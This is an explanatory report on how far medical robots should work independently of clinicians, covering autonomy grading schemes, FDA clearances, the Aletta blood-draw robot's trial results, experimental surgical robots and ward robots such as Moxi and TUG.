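# Should medical robots assist clinicians or work independently? Safety, accountability and security

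## How medical robots share work with clinicians

Medical robots are programmed machines that move instruments, supplies or a patient's limbs in the course of care. Some copy the movements of a surgeon's hand, while others cut bone or draw blood along a path planned by software. Histories of these robots usually start in 1985. *The evolution of robotics*, a review of dental implant robots, describes how doctors in Los Angeles used an industrial arm, the Puma 200, to place a needle for a brain biopsy that year.

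The main question about medical robots is how much of a clinical task they should do without a nurse or doctor in control. A clinician who controls every movement can correct a mistake as it happens, but the work depends on that person being present, alert and connected to the machine. A robot that works alone needs less staff time, but there may be nobody nearby when it goes wrong. The risk of attack complicates the choice, because an intruder might interfere with the link between a surgeon and a robot, or feed false readings to a robot that works alone.

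An assistant robot takes clinical actions only when a clinician controls it or approves each action. Under supervised autonomy, the robot carries out the task itself, but a named clinician starts it, watches and can stop it. An independent robot completes a clinical task without needing a clinician while it works.

### The main kinds of robot

The best-known surgical robots are teleoperated, meaning that a person at a console controls their movements from the same room or from far away. The da Vinci system, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical, dominates this group. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) reports almost 7,000 installed systems and over 10 million procedures. The da Vinci filters out hand tremor but plans no movements of its own. In *Safety of Surgical Robots and IEC 80601-2-77* (2019), Chinzei, who led the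 project to write the first international safety standard for surgical robots, describes the da Vinci as totally controlled by the surgeon.

Other surgical robots cut, drill or place needles according to a plan. The TSolution One, from Think Surgical, mills bone to fit an artificial hip or knee. The AquaBeam, from Procept BioRobotics, removes prostate tissue with a jet of water. In these operations, surgeons use their skill much more to prepare and check the plan than to move the tool.

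Standalone procedure robots, such as the Aletta blood-draw robot, do a whole small procedure at their own station. Ward robots carry supplies, disinfect rooms or help staff with patients, and most never break the skin. The grading schemes below developed around surgery and fit ward robots less well.

### Six levels of autonomy

Most writers use a scale from a two-page editorial, *Medical robotics*. In it, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) noted that carmakers had agreed levels of automation for road vehicles but that medical robots had no equivalent, so they proposed six levels "to stimulate discussions". The table lists these levels, with a device for each level that has one. The devices at levels 0 and 1 come from *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (Attanasio, Scaglioni and colleagues), a survey of the technology. Those at levels 2 and 3 come from *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical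 robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024), a review of machines on the American market.

| Level | Division of work | Device |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | da Vinci: the surgeon drives the instruments from a console |
| 1, robot assistance | The human keeps continuous control and the robot guides or supports the movement | Mako: assists the surgeon in joint replacement |
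| 2, task autonomy | The human starts a specific task and the robot performs it | AquaBeam: removes prostate tissue once the treatment map is complete |
| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot proposes a strategy and the human chooses or approves it | Mona Lisa: proposes a prostate biopsy plan and positions the needle guide |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | No agreed example |
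| 5, full autonomy | The robot performs an entire operation with no human needed | None |

The operator's control changes from continuous to discrete between levels 1 and 2. At level 1 a surgeon's hand is always on the instrument, even if the robot stops it from straying. At level 2 the surgeon gives an instruction, such as where a row of stitches should go, and then watches the robot carry it out. At level 3 the robot also plans the strategy, which the surgeon approves. At level 4 the robot also makes medical decisions, and Yang and colleagues compared it to a trainee surgeon operating under a senior one. They placed level 5 "in the realm of science fiction".

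A robot's level of autonomy doesn't show how difficult its surroundings or task are. Yang and colleagues themselves warned that level 3 in a home-assistance robot and level 3 in a surgical robot could pose very different technical and regulatory problems. Nagy and Haidegger therefore add two scales, one for the difficulty of the surroundings and one for the difficulty of the task. On the first, bone sits in the middle because it is rigid, below soft tissue, which deforms and moves. On the second, stopping an acute bleed ranks above suturing because it requires anatomical knowledge and the ability to predict what will happen next.

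### Who generates, selects, executes and monitors

In the same year as the six levels, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets safety standards for electrical equipment, published a finer scheme in its technical report TR 60601-4-1, *Medical electrical equipment* (2017). Yang and colleagues assign one grade to the whole machine, whereas the report divides a task into four functions: generating the options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the execution. The human, the machine or both together can perform each function. Even if no function were shared, assigning each one to the human or the machine would give sixteen possible arrangements, more than six levels can distinguish.

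A bone-milling robot such as the TSolution One shows how the functions can be divided between surgeon and machine. Before the operation, the planning software generates most of the cutting plan from images of the patient's anatomy. The surgeon makes the selection by reviewing the plan, changing it if necessary and approving it. In the operating room, the surgeon registers the anatomy by matching the plan to the position of the real bone. The robot then executes the plan by milling the cavity. Both monitor the milling, as the robot tracks its own progress while the surgeon watches the screen and the cutting tool and can intervene.

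Small changes in that arrangement move the robot along a range from assistant to independent. If the surgeon held the cutter and the robot only kept it inside a boundary, they would share execution and the robot would be an assistant. When the robot mills and the surgeon watches, the robot works under supervised autonomy. If the software also chose the plan and began without approval, the robot would take over selection, even if a surgeon were still watching. The robot would be independent only if the surgeon could leave the room and the robot detected and handled its own errors. A robot can be near one end of the range for execution and near the other for selection.

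The IEC report's worked examples include a bone-reshaping robot and an automated external defibrillator, the device that bystanders use on a person in cardiac arrest. The defibrillator is included because equipment can have a degree of autonomy without being a robot. The report lists more consistent procedures, faster reactions and lower overall risk among the reasons for adding autonomy. Its guidance for manufacturers also covers the operator's awareness of the situation, reaction time and ability to detect a malfunction. When a machine takes over a function, the operator's job changes, and the design has to make the new job possible.

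IEC offers three methods (descriptive, binary and weighted) for turning the four functions into a classification, so two careful assessors may reach different results. A replacement edition of IEC's *Medical electrical equipment*, numbered TS 80601-4-1, is in preparation. It would extend the guidance to medical software and adopt the term "level of autonomy".

### What the American regulator has cleared

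Lee and colleagues provide the best available count of surgical robots by level of autonomy. They searched the databases of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to December 2023, screened 37,981 records and identified 49 surgical robots that the agency had cleared since 2015, including older machines with new clearances. They graded each robot by its most autonomous feature. Forty-two were at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3, with none higher. The FDA cleared 44 through its 510(k) route, for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and the other five through its De Novo route, for devices with no such equivalent.

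Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical testing data in their records: all three at level 3, three of the four at level 2, and 13 of the 42 at level 1. The more autonomous robots had such data more often, but the seven at levels 2 and 3 are too few to establish a general pattern.

Lee and colleagues read their results as a trend toward greater autonomy, but the trend is slight. Two of the level 3 robots, for prostate biopsy and hair transplants, first won clearance in 2011, and the third, the TSolution One, in 2015. No new level 3 robot followed in the next eight years. The growth came at level 2, with two new robots in 2017 and one in 2023.

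The review grades each robot by its most autonomous feature, so some largely teleoperated robots are rated level 2. One is the Senhance, a laparoscopic surgery system whose listed features include automated camera control. Another is the CorPath GRX, which a doctor steers through blood vessels with a joystick but which is at level 2 because it has a set of automated movements. Rating seven robots above level 1 also fits poorly with the FDA's terminology. Since 2015 the agency has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices", reasoning that the surgeon directly and continuously controls every cleared system.

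The count leaves out robots that deliver radiation or focused ultrasound without an incision, and it was not meant to cover ward robots. One researcher did the screening. The count covers 2015–2023, so it omits robots that the FDA cleared in 2024 or later. No newer count seems to have replaced it. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a review from August 2026, still treats it as the most rigorous mapping, and *The robotic PIANO*, from October 2026, relies on the same period.

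### A disputed grade

Experts disagree about how to grade the autonomy of even familiar robots. Yang and colleagues put teleoperated robots at level 0, and Attanasio and colleagues accordingly describe most commercial platforms as having no autonomy. Lee and colleagues reserve level 0 for surgery without a robot, which moves teleoperation up to level 1. The one-level difference comes from these definitions and does not show that the industry has advanced.

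Ratings vary more widely for bone milling, with three different levels given to much the same task, a machine cutting bone along an approved path under supervision. Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One at level 3 because it generates a patient-specific plan that the surgeon approves. In *Surgery 4.0*, Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026) put robotic bone milling at level 4. They give the same level to laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye before the lasers cut the flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery*, a dental review from July 2026, puts robots that drill the jaw to a plan at level 2.

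Gumbs and colleagues grade autonomy by who alters the tissue, which in bone milling is the machine. Lee and colleagues also consider who makes the decisions. Under their definition, a level 4 robot selects the best plan itself, adjusts it during the operation and can finish even if the surgeon never intervenes. A robot that follows a path the surgeon has approved does not meet that definition, and it does not make medical decisions in the sense Yang and colleagues intended. Attanasio and colleagues distinguish automatic machines, which behave predictably and fail when conditions change too much, from autonomous ones, which can replan. Under this distinction, a mill on a fixed path is automatic.

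Under the published definitions, level 4 is too high for bone milling. There is a case for level 2, since Lee and colleagues also expect a level 3 robot to monitor the surgical field and update its strategy. *Surgery 4.0* is a perspective article, and its grades do not come from a systematic assessment, but it is right that patients have for years accepted machines that act on the body without a human operating them. Gumbs and colleagues add the pacemaker, which senses and corrects the heartbeat with no clinician involved, and call it level 5 "in all but name".

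The level assigned to a robot could affect how it is regulated. Yang and colleagues argued that a robot at level 5, and possibly at level 4, would be both a device and a practitioner of medicine. The FDA regulates devices and leaves medical practice to the profession, so such a robot might need a licence from medical bodies as well as FDA clearance. Lee and colleagues report speculation that robots at levels 4 and 5 would have to go through premarket approval, the agency's most demanding route. An industry survey that Yang and colleagues cite put the average cost of bringing a device to market at about $31 million under the 510(k) route and $94 million under premarket approval. If bone milling were really level 4, a level 4 robot would already have reached the market through the easier 510(k) route.

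Regulators have begun to consider autonomy as a measure of risk in its own right. In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to the law firm Katten's *FDA seeks public feedback on regulatory approach for generative AI*, the paper would tie regulatory expectations to a device's clinical significance and its level of autonomy. The paper is not policy and does not deal specifically with robots. But if a device's level of autonomy helps decide how much evidence its manufacturer must produce, the manufacturer has a reason to argue for a low level.

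*Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a July 2026 review of robots across clinical care, recommends replacing the single label from 0 to 5 with separate reports of what the robot can do, what its AI can recommend, how far the work can proceed without human input and who holds authority over it. A single number would not show, for example, that a ward robot can cross a hospital alone but needs a nurse's approval to hand over a medicine.

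### Safety, security, integrity and availability

Safety is protection from accidental harm. Factories traditionally protected people by keeping them away from moving robots, and the first international standard for industrial robots, in 1992, required that separation. A surgical robot, however, has to touch the patient, who may be under anaesthetic and unable to move away. Chinzei points out that a surgeon doing keyhole surgery must watch the camera view inside the body and cannot also watch the robot's arms outside it. A nurse or assistant may be the one who sees that an arm is about to press on the patient, and the draft standard Chinzei describes allows staff other than the surgeon to watch for this.

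Security is protection from deliberate interference. An outsider who used a stolen staff password to change a robot's settings before an operation would breach security, even if no patient were harmed. Precautions against accidents may not cover this case, because an attacker can choose when to act and try to hide the change.

Integrity means that data, commands and software are correct and that nobody has altered them without authority. In the bone-milling example, the plan loaded in the robot must be the one the surgeon approved. File corruption or an intruder could change the loaded plan, so integrity matters to both safety and security. The draft standard treats integrity as part of safety. Under it, a surgical robot must pose no unacceptable risk if the information essential to the operation, or the control of its instruments, degrades.

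Availability means a system works when people need it. A hospital loses availability if its network fails and its delivery robots stop in the corridors, even if no robot is damaged and no data have changed. Availability can conflict with safety. A milling robot that halts at every doubtful reading will rarely cut in the wrong place, but each halt leaves an anaesthetised patient with an open wound until the robot restarts or a surgeon finishes by hand.

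## Procedures robots now carry out themselves

On 19 August 2026 the FDA authorised the Aletta, a blood-draw robot made by the Dutch company Vitestro, for adults in outpatient settings. The FDA (2026) called it the first standalone robot that can draw blood from an arm without hands-on operator intervention. One phlebotomist, someone trained to draw blood, may oversee up to three Alettas at once.

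Supporters of more independent robots mainly argue that these robots could ease staff shortages, work more consistently than people and make care easier to get, and that a robot controlling its own movements avoids the signal delay between a distant surgeon and the instruments. The Aletta is the best current test of the first three arguments because it does all the needle work in one of the most common procedures in medicine.

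The Aletta is a first for the United States, but other countries already had blood-draw robots. *Intelligent blood collection robot*, a review of the field, reports that several companies' machines are in clinical use at leading Chinese hospitals. One of them, MagicNurse, had drawn blood from volunteers more than 3,000 times by January 2021 and succeeded on the first puncture about 95% of the time. The Aletta has had a CE mark, which allows sale in Europe, since 2024. The technology has improved since the first human trial of such a machine. Rutgers' *First clinical trial of an automated blood drawing and testing device* reports that the prototype succeeded with 87% of 31 participants.

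### A robotic blood draw, step by step

The supervising phlebotomist first loads a cartridge of labelled tubes in the order the robot should fill them. The robot guides the patient in positioning their arm, and the patient or the supervisor presses a button to start.

The robot then uses near-infrared light to build a model of the arm and set a starting position for the ultrasound probe. Ultrasound shows the depth, diameter and direction of each vein, and Doppler ultrasound distinguishes veins from arteries by showing the direction of blood flow. In the podcast interview *Performance, safety, and patient experience of an autonomous robotic phlebotomy device*, Giesen (2026), Vitestro's chief medical officer and the lead author of its main trial, explained that near-infrared light alone would miss deep veins, so the robot would have to exclude many patients with obesity or difficult veins.

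A blood-drawing robot's most important decision is whether to insert the needle at all. It does so only if a vein meets set criteria for size, depth and orientation. If none does, a phlebotomist takes over. No clinician approves the chosen vein, whereas a surgeon using a bone-milling robot approves the cutting plan before the robot starts.

The Aletta sprays the skin with disinfectant throughout the ultrasound scan. Once it has found a suitable vein, it applies a tourniquet, inserts the needle, fills the tubes and turns them over to mix the blood. It then disposes of the needle and puts on a bandage. If the patient moves too much, the needle detaches automatically and the draw stops. Other sensors can pause the procedure and alert the supervisor.

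The phlebotomist starts each session, stays available throughout, confirms the order of the tubes and checks afterwards that each is full enough. A trained professional cleans the machine between patients. Giesen expects supervisors to spend much of their time reassuring patients and helping them use the technology, and compares the arrangement to supermarket self-service checkouts.

The Aletta therefore works under supervised autonomy. It is close to independent while the needle is in the arm, because a phlebotomist overseeing three machines cannot watch them all continuously. The robot has to detect many problems itself and call for help.

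### What the Aletta trial found

The published evidence comes from the ADOPT trial (Autonomous Blood Drawing Optimization and Performance Testing), which Vitestro ran in Dutch outpatient departments. The latest results cover three hospital sites in 2025. According to epocrates' *First autonomous blood draw robot authorized by FDA* (2026), a summary for clinicians, the robot screened 1,743 patients and found no suitable vein in 110 (6%). It attempted a draw in the other 1,633 and succeeded on the first stick in 94.5% of them.

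Adverse events occurred in 0.6% of draws, or about ten patients. All were mild and passed without lasting effects. The most common were vasovagal reactions, the faintness some people feel when they give blood. The rate of haemolysis, in which red blood cells burst and spoil the sample, was 0.3%, lower than is typical in laboratories.

Earlier reports from the same trial gave similar success rates. *Vitestro’s robotic blood drawing device meets trial endpoints* (Deswal, 2024) reported 95% for the pivotal phase. This makes the 2026 result less likely to be a fluke, but each report came from the manufacturer's own trial.

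ADOPT had no comparison group. It compared the robot's success rate with published rates of 93% to 97% for trained American phlebotomists, not with the results of phlebotomists drawing blood from similar patients at the same sites. Those published rates may come from hospitals whose patients were easier or harder to draw blood from. Vitestro also funded the trial, and 1,633 draws are too few to rule out a rare serious injury.

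The FDA may not have based its authorisation on ADOPT alone. Its announcement refers to clinical data from patients with varying health, skin tones and ease of access to veins, but does not name the trial. According to epocrates, nobody had published the data the agency reviewed by 20 August, the day after the authorisation.

### Counting the patients the robot declines

The FDA describes the Aletta's success rate as comparable to or better than that of trained phlebotomists "when it proceeds with a stick". The robot does not proceed if it finds no suitable vein, so the rate excludes these patients, who are probably also the ones phlebotomists find hardest.

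The same trial gives different answers depending on who counts. The table uses the published percentages to work out approximate numbers of patients.

| Measure | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First stick succeeded, among patients the robot attempted | 1,543 of 1,633 | 94.5% |
| First stick succeeded, among all patients screened | 1,543 of 1,743 | 88.5% |
| First stick failed, among all patients screened | 90 of 1,743 | 5.2% |
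| No sample after the first attempt or refusal | 200 of 1,743 | 11.5% |

The 94.5% figure is reasonable for a patient worried about a missed needle. About one in twenty of the people screened had a failed stick, which is within the 3% to 7% implied by the published rates for phlebotomists. Declining a patient with no visible vein is good clinical behaviour because it spares them a needle that would probably have missed.

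The 88.5% figure is the more useful one for a laboratory manager deciding how many staff to employ, because about one patient in nine still needed another attempt or a phlebotomist. Albert, writing in the trade magazine CAP Today, reports a first-stick rate of about 92% for the phlebotomists at Northwestern Memorial Hospital. The robot's rate is slightly higher than that if its refusals are excluded, but slightly lower if they count as failures.

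Hospitals would use the robot and phlebotomists together, so neither comparison is entirely fair. Phlebotomists usually succeed on the first stick with 75% to 85% of people with difficult veins. If they did as well with the 110 patients the robot declined, the combined service would succeed on the first stick with about 93% to 94% of all patients, roughly what phlebotomists achieve alone.

Refusals may affect the robot's success rate most among patients with difficult veins. The robot succeeded with 92.7% of patients who described their own veins as difficult, compared with the usual 75% to 85% for manual draws. However, the robot's figure includes only patients in whom it had already found a suitable vein. Ultrasound may well provide a large advantage, but a fair test would give phlebotomists the same patients, and preferably the same ultrasound images.

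Other manufacturers also leave out patients the robot did not puncture when they calculate success rates. In *Clinical application of a fully automated blood collection robot and its assessment*, a study of a Chinese robot, 6,255 patients agreed to a robotic draw. The researchers excluded 164 because of tattoos or scars, 75 withdrew and the robot rejected 50. The robot succeeded with 5,628 of the remaining 5,966, a reported rate of 94.3%. The rate is 90% when everyone who agreed is included.

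Some patients will also decline the robot. In ADOPT, 90% of those surveyed rated the pain as similar to or less than that of a manual draw, but 18% said they would prefer a person next time. An American study found that 86% of 78 outpatients would accept a robotic draw, but they had tried only a machine that scanned for veins. Mayo Clinic's *A Study Of Patient Acceptance Evaluation For The Autonomous Robotic Phlebotomy Device* describes its study device as non-functional and non-invasive. Mayo Clinic is also an investor in Vitestro, according to MedTech Dive. Giesen says patients should always be able to choose a manual draw, which means keeping phlebotomists who can do one.

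### Surgery on models and removed organs

Surgery is much harder for a robot than drawing blood. Organs move and change shape as the robot pulls or cuts them, and a wrong cut may be impossible to undo. Robots such as the AquaBeam and the TSolution One already remove tissue from patients, but they follow a plan that a surgeon has approved. Researchers are trying to build robots that respond to soft tissue as it changes.

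Most of this technology is still pre-clinical, according to *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 32 studies of robots that do part of the work alongside a surgeon. Of these studies, 62% used phantoms, which are artificial models of the body, and the rest used computer simulations or removed tissue. The reviewers looked for tests of this kind, so their sample does not show how often such robots reach patients.

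About 70% of the studies in the review involved moving the endoscope, the camera inside the body. Surgeons often reported less mental and physical work when a robot held the camera. These gains support using robots as assistants, since the surgeon kept control of the operation in every case.

Even camera work can be difficult to automate. Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Endoscope Guidance*, trained a robot to follow spoken requests and tested it ten times on each of six tasks in a phantom. It always succeeded at focusing on an area, pulling back for a wider view and holding still. It succeeded eight times out of ten at finding or following an instrument, and five times out of ten at levelling the picture. Levelling took it 36 seconds on average, compared with about 10 for a person. The software processed only the current image,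 without any record of how the camera had just moved, so it sometimes repeated the same correction.

Removed organs are a more realistic test than phantoms because they have real tissue and vary from one animal to another. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a robot on pig gallbladders. One part of its software chose the next step and wrote it as a plain-language instruction, and another part turned the instruction into movements. Clipping and cutting the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body took 17 steps. The robot completed all of them on eight gallbladders without a person taking over.

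SRT-H repeatedly corrected its own mistakes, for example by trying again after a poor grasp. This matters for a robot that works alone, because a machine that can only follow a fixed sequence will carry on after an error. However, SRT-H was slower than an expert surgeon, and it was tested on removed organs, which do not bleed or move with breathing. The experiment also covered only one stage of a gallbladder operation.

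### Surgery in live animals

Three years before the SRT-H study, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitched together two ends of small intestine in live pigs through keyhole incisions (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022, *Autonomous robotic laparoscopic surgery for intestinal anastomosis*). The software proposed plans for the stitches, an operator chose one, and the robot sewed. STAR placed its stitches more consistently than surgeons did by hand or with a teleoperated robot.

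STAR relied on planning software written by engineers and on markers that helped it track the tissue. Newer robots learn from recordings of surgeons. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, September 2026) reports using this approach to remove the appendix from live rabbits. Several of the researchers work for Rosota, a South Korean company.

The team attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations on four live rabbits, just over two hours in total. They used these recordings to train a program that controls two robot arms. The program uses the camera image and the position of each instrument to produce a short sequence of movements, which it updates several times a second. It can also switch on the electric current that cuts and seals tissue.

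Yee and colleagues then tried the robot once on each of four other rabbits, all on the same day. The surgeon placed the instruments, checked their starting positions and handed over control. In three of the four animals, the robot grasped the appendix, lifted it, brought the second instrument into place and cut, all without the surgeon touching the instruments. This took 34, 17 and 15 seconds, excluding preparation and the rest of the operation.

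In the fourth rabbit, one robot arm started in an awkward position, and a safety limit on its joints stopped it before the program could act. The surgeon finished the operation by hand. All four animals survived the following week of observation, and the team found no gross abnormalities. The failure caused no apparent harm because the robot stopped early and a capable surgeon was already there.

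The surgeon also stayed involved throughout the three successful operations, pressing a key to indicate whether the program should approach, lift or cut. Yee and colleagues call this shared autonomy and say explicitly that they do not claim full autonomy.

The team had intended software to identify the phase of the operation from the video. But with the camera used in the live operations, its answer matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time. In earlier simulations, the program safely reached the tissue and closed its instrument in 81% of runs when it had the correct phase, but in only 25% when the video software supplied the phase.

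The safety measurements were good while the robot was in control. A keyhole instrument should pivot around the point where it enters the body, because pushing sideways there can injure the patient. The robot's error at this point never exceeded 0.84 mm, and the system would have aborted at 5 mm. All the readings above 5 mm that day occurred while a person was teleoperating the arms. The cutting instrument was also closed whenever the robot applied current, as it should be. But the robot was in control for only 66 seconds across the three operations, and a person could block the current at any time.

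A robot that copies a surgeon's movements closely is not necessarily safe. In the simulations, the team compared versions of the program that differed in how much of the image-processing software had been retrained. As more was retrained, the program's movements matched the recorded ones more closely, but the share of simulated runs with a dangerous error at the entry point rose from 6% to 69%. A program can copy individual movements accurately and still respond badly when its own actions change the scene.

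In the three experiments with SRT-H, STAR and the rabbits, robots carried out parts of soft-tissue operations on removed organs and in live animals, but not in human patients. The experiments do not show that a robot can manage a whole operation, including unexpected bleeding or unusual anatomy.

### Shortages, consistency, access and delay

Staff shortages are the most immediate reason to use the Aletta. Bob Barrett, who interviewed Giesen for the podcast, said annual turnover among phlebotomists approaches 50% in some places. If one person can safely oversee three machines, a laboratory could serve more patients with the same staff. Labcorp, a large testing company that employs phlebotomists, has invested in Vitestro through its venture arm.

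The size of the saving is still uncertain. A draw takes about two and a half minutes, so three machines running without a break could in theory handle 72 patients an hour. At the trial's rates, about eight of them would leave without a sample. The real number would be lower, because the two and a half minutes, Albert reports, run only from tourniquet to bandage. The scan, the cleaning and the loading of tubes add time. The trial's success rate shows that the robot can do the task, but the case for using it to ease staff shortages depends on how many patients each member of staff can serve.

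The surgical experiments give little support to the argument that robots would ease staff shortages. A surgeon stood by throughout the rabbit operations, chose each phase and had to finish one of the four by hand. Hospitals would save surgeons' time only if the robot could work safely while the surgeon did something else.

The evidence that robots work consistently is better. The Aletta controls the time and pressure of the tourniquet, inserts the needle at a set speed and mixes every tube the same way. Giesen argues that this removes the variation between phlebotomists, and the low rate of haemolysis fits his claim. STAR's evenly spaced stitches are also evidence of consistency. But consistent movements are useful only if the robot has identified the situation correctly. In the rabbit study, the program moved its instruments precisely, but its companion software misidentified the phase of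 the operation when the camera changed.

The Aletta could improve access by shortening queues at clinics that already have phlebotomists. It does not yet help places that have none, because the FDA requires a supervisor with phlebotomy training. The authorisation also excludes children and hospital inpatients. Patients with the most difficult veins may still need a person to draw their blood, so a clinic that kept only enough staff to supervise its machines could make access worse for them.

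Signal delay is an argument for autonomy mainly in remote surgery. When a surgeon operates a robot from another city, images and commands take time to travel, and the robot may act on a command that no longer fits the scene. A robot that reacts to its own camera does not wait for the network. In the rabbit study, a computer typically took 24 milliseconds to calculate the next movements, well within the 200 milliseconds available.

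Local control does not remove every delay. The robot arms in that study took 85 milliseconds to begin responding to a command and longer to complete the movement, so the program had to plan ahead. None of these experiments compared a robot working by itself with a surgeon operating over a slow connection. They suggest that a robot could continue a short, well-defined step without waiting for a remote surgeon, but in the rabbits the surgeon still had to say when to begin each step.

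## Robots on the ward and the work of nurses

At Cedars-Sinai, a 900-bed hospital in Los Angeles, a robot called Moxi can collect lab samples from a patient's room, drop off toiletries, call a lift and go to its next job by itself. It doesn't decide which tests the patient needs. Moxi's maker, Diligent Robotics, has placed it in 25 American hospitals, according to CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries*.

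Moxi finds its own way through the building. Many ward robots can move independently like this but lack clinical independence, which would mean deciding what a patient needs. The Aletta blood-draw robot, by contrast, stays at its station but decides whether to insert a needle.

### What ward robots do by themselves

Delivery is the most established job for robots on the ward. Cedars-Sinai says its nurses call or text the Moxi robot from hospital phones, and that it uses its arm to get through doors and carries goods in three locked drawers. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes a robot with less freedom of movement, which takes infusions to the wards of a Chinese hospital along preprogrammed routes. In both cases, staff choose the load and the destination.

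Machines that prepare doses mostly stay in one place. Omnicell's I.V. Station automates drug preparation. Dispensing cabinets store medicines on the ward and release them to nurses. These machines carry out a prescription but don't choose the drug.

*Artificial Intelligence in Nursing* describes ROBEAR, a Japanese robot that can help a patient stand or lift them into a wheelchair. A lifting robot can drop someone even if it makes no clinical decisions, so a lack of clinical independence does not make a robot safe. NEURA Robotics avoids this risk with a robot that moves only empty beds. Few lifting robots have reached wards. *Nursing Robots Can Reduce Nursing Workload in General Adult Wards* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 199 reports of nursing robots. More of the reports covered moving patients than any other task, but only 15.6% of all the robots were in use.

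Robots that take readings have slightly more clinical independence. In *An Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant*, Lim, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested a humanoid robot called Florence on a general ward in Singapore. Florence drove to the bedside, recognised the patient's face and measured temperature, blood pressure and blood oxygen. Nurses still had to decide what the readings meant. Some wanted the robot to flag abnormal results, which would give it a small part of that judgement.

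Some companion robots are controlled by staff, while others converse on their own. Staff at Alberta Children's Hospital use a tablet to control MEDi, a small humanoid that tells stories and teaches breathing exercises, and they can type words for it to say. Norbert, a robot with a teddy bear's face, holds its own conversations with older patients in New York and Chicago and takes their vital signs without touching them. Infobae's *Este robot cuida y acompaña pacientes de más de 65 años* (2026), which relies on the account of the company behind the robot, reports that Norbert remembers details such as the name of a patient's cat.

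A talking robot comes closer to clinical independence when it gives medical information. *First AI robot clinician is tested on skills in Dutch hospital* (IO+, 2026) describes a pilot in which 21 patients with osteoarthritis talked to Furhat, a robot with a projected face. Its information came from websites that clinicians had checked. Patients and staff generally found its answers accurate, but the clinicians thought it packed too much advice into each sentence.

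### One medicine delivery, from order to bedside

The TUG, a robotic cart made by Aethon in which researchers found security flaws in 2022, automates only the transport step of a medicine delivery. *Use of Robots in Critical Care*, a systematic review, describes the procedure. After a doctor's order reaches the pharmacy, staff prepare the medicine, summon the robot, enter its stops and load it. The robot drives to the ward, where a nurse unloads it. The TUG did not carry controlled drugs or medicines that patients needed immediately, so people still had to deliver those.

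Most of the nurse's checks come after the robot has finished. The details vary between hospitals, but a nurse typically makes the following checks.

| Stage | What the nurse checks | What could happen without the check |
|---|---|---|
| New order | The drug and dose make sense for this patient | A prescribing mistake goes unquestioned |
| Unloading | The contents match the order and are in date | A loading mistake or expired medicine reaches the bedside |
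| At the bedside | The patient's identity and allergies | The wrong person receives the medicine |
| Before the dose | The patient's condition has not changed since the order | A patient whose blood pressure has fallen receives a drug that lowers it further |
| Giving the dose | The patient understands the medicine and can take it | The patient refuses, drops or chokes on a tablet |
| Afterwards | The patient has swallowed it and is not reacting badly | The record shows a dose the patient never took, or a reaction goes unnoticed |

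Software could take over some of these checks. Florence, for example, used face recognition to identify patients, but it told them to take their medicine and had no way to confirm that they had. One nurse in the Singapore study estimated that 80% of patients needed help with their medicines, including someone to pour the water. *Nurse's Mechanical Helper* reports concern at hospitals in Texas that Moxi could not read expiry dates.

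The check before the dose is probably the hardest to automate, because it depends on noticing that a patient seems different from how they were that morning. If a robot handed over the medicine alone, the hospital would need another reason for a nurse to visit then.

### Time saved, measured and claimed

Some of the clearest measurements come from TUG, but they mainly show savings in the pharmacy. The average time between receiving an order and sending out the medicine fell by 29.6%, according to *Use of Robots in Critical Care*. Technicians spent 7.2 fewer hours on deliveries, worth an estimated $14,100 a year. However, nurses had to take over sorting and storing medicines from the technicians.

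In *The translation and implementation of robotics and embodied AI in healthcare*, Tulk Jesso, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) say there is no peer-reviewed evidence that either TUG or Moxi is useful. That claim is too strong for TUG, given the pharmacy results. It draws on *A systematic review of collaborative robots for nurses*, in which Babalola, Gaston and colleagues (2024) considered only work published since 2018, so may have missed older studies. They found 28 studies in which people used robots in real or simulated hospital settings, but few of the robots were designed to relieve nurses of paperwork or deliveries.

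The criticism of Moxi is harder to answer. Tietze and McBride (2020), in *Robotics and the Impact on Nursing Practice*, studied the robot at three Texas hospitals for the American Nurses Association, in collaboration with Diligent. Staff described faster deliveries and more time with patients, but these findings came from interviews and site visits, not timed comparisons. Tietze and McBride concluded that such robots suit repetitive, low-risk tasks and cannot deliver skilled nursing care.

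Diligent's own figures are much larger. According to The Robot Report, the company says Moxi has made over a million deliveries and saved staff more than 575,000 hours and 1.5 billion steps, or about 35 minutes and 1,500 steps per delivery. But walking 1,500 steps takes only about 15 minutes, and Moxi itself averages 20 to 26 minutes per task. The hours may include time spent searching or waiting, but without a measured comparison they are best treated as a marketing estimate. Cedars-Sinai reported a more modest saving of nearly 300 miles of walking in the first six weeks, or about seven miles a day across its clinical teams.

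Claims for Nurabot, a nursing robot from the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn, are also difficult to assess. NVIDIA, which supplies its AI technology, reports that using the robot has reduced nurses' workload by 30%, but Digital Watch's *Nurabot to assist nurses with routine tasks* describes a reduction of "up to 30%" only as a possibility.

Song and colleagues made the boldest estimate, calculating that robots could replace 62% of direct nursing time on general wards. They used observations of 7,073 patients in six Chinese hospitals in 2016, who each received an average of 2.32 hours of direct nursing a day. Of this, 1.44 hours went to 26 tasks that at least one robot could reportedly do, even if that robot existed only as a design.

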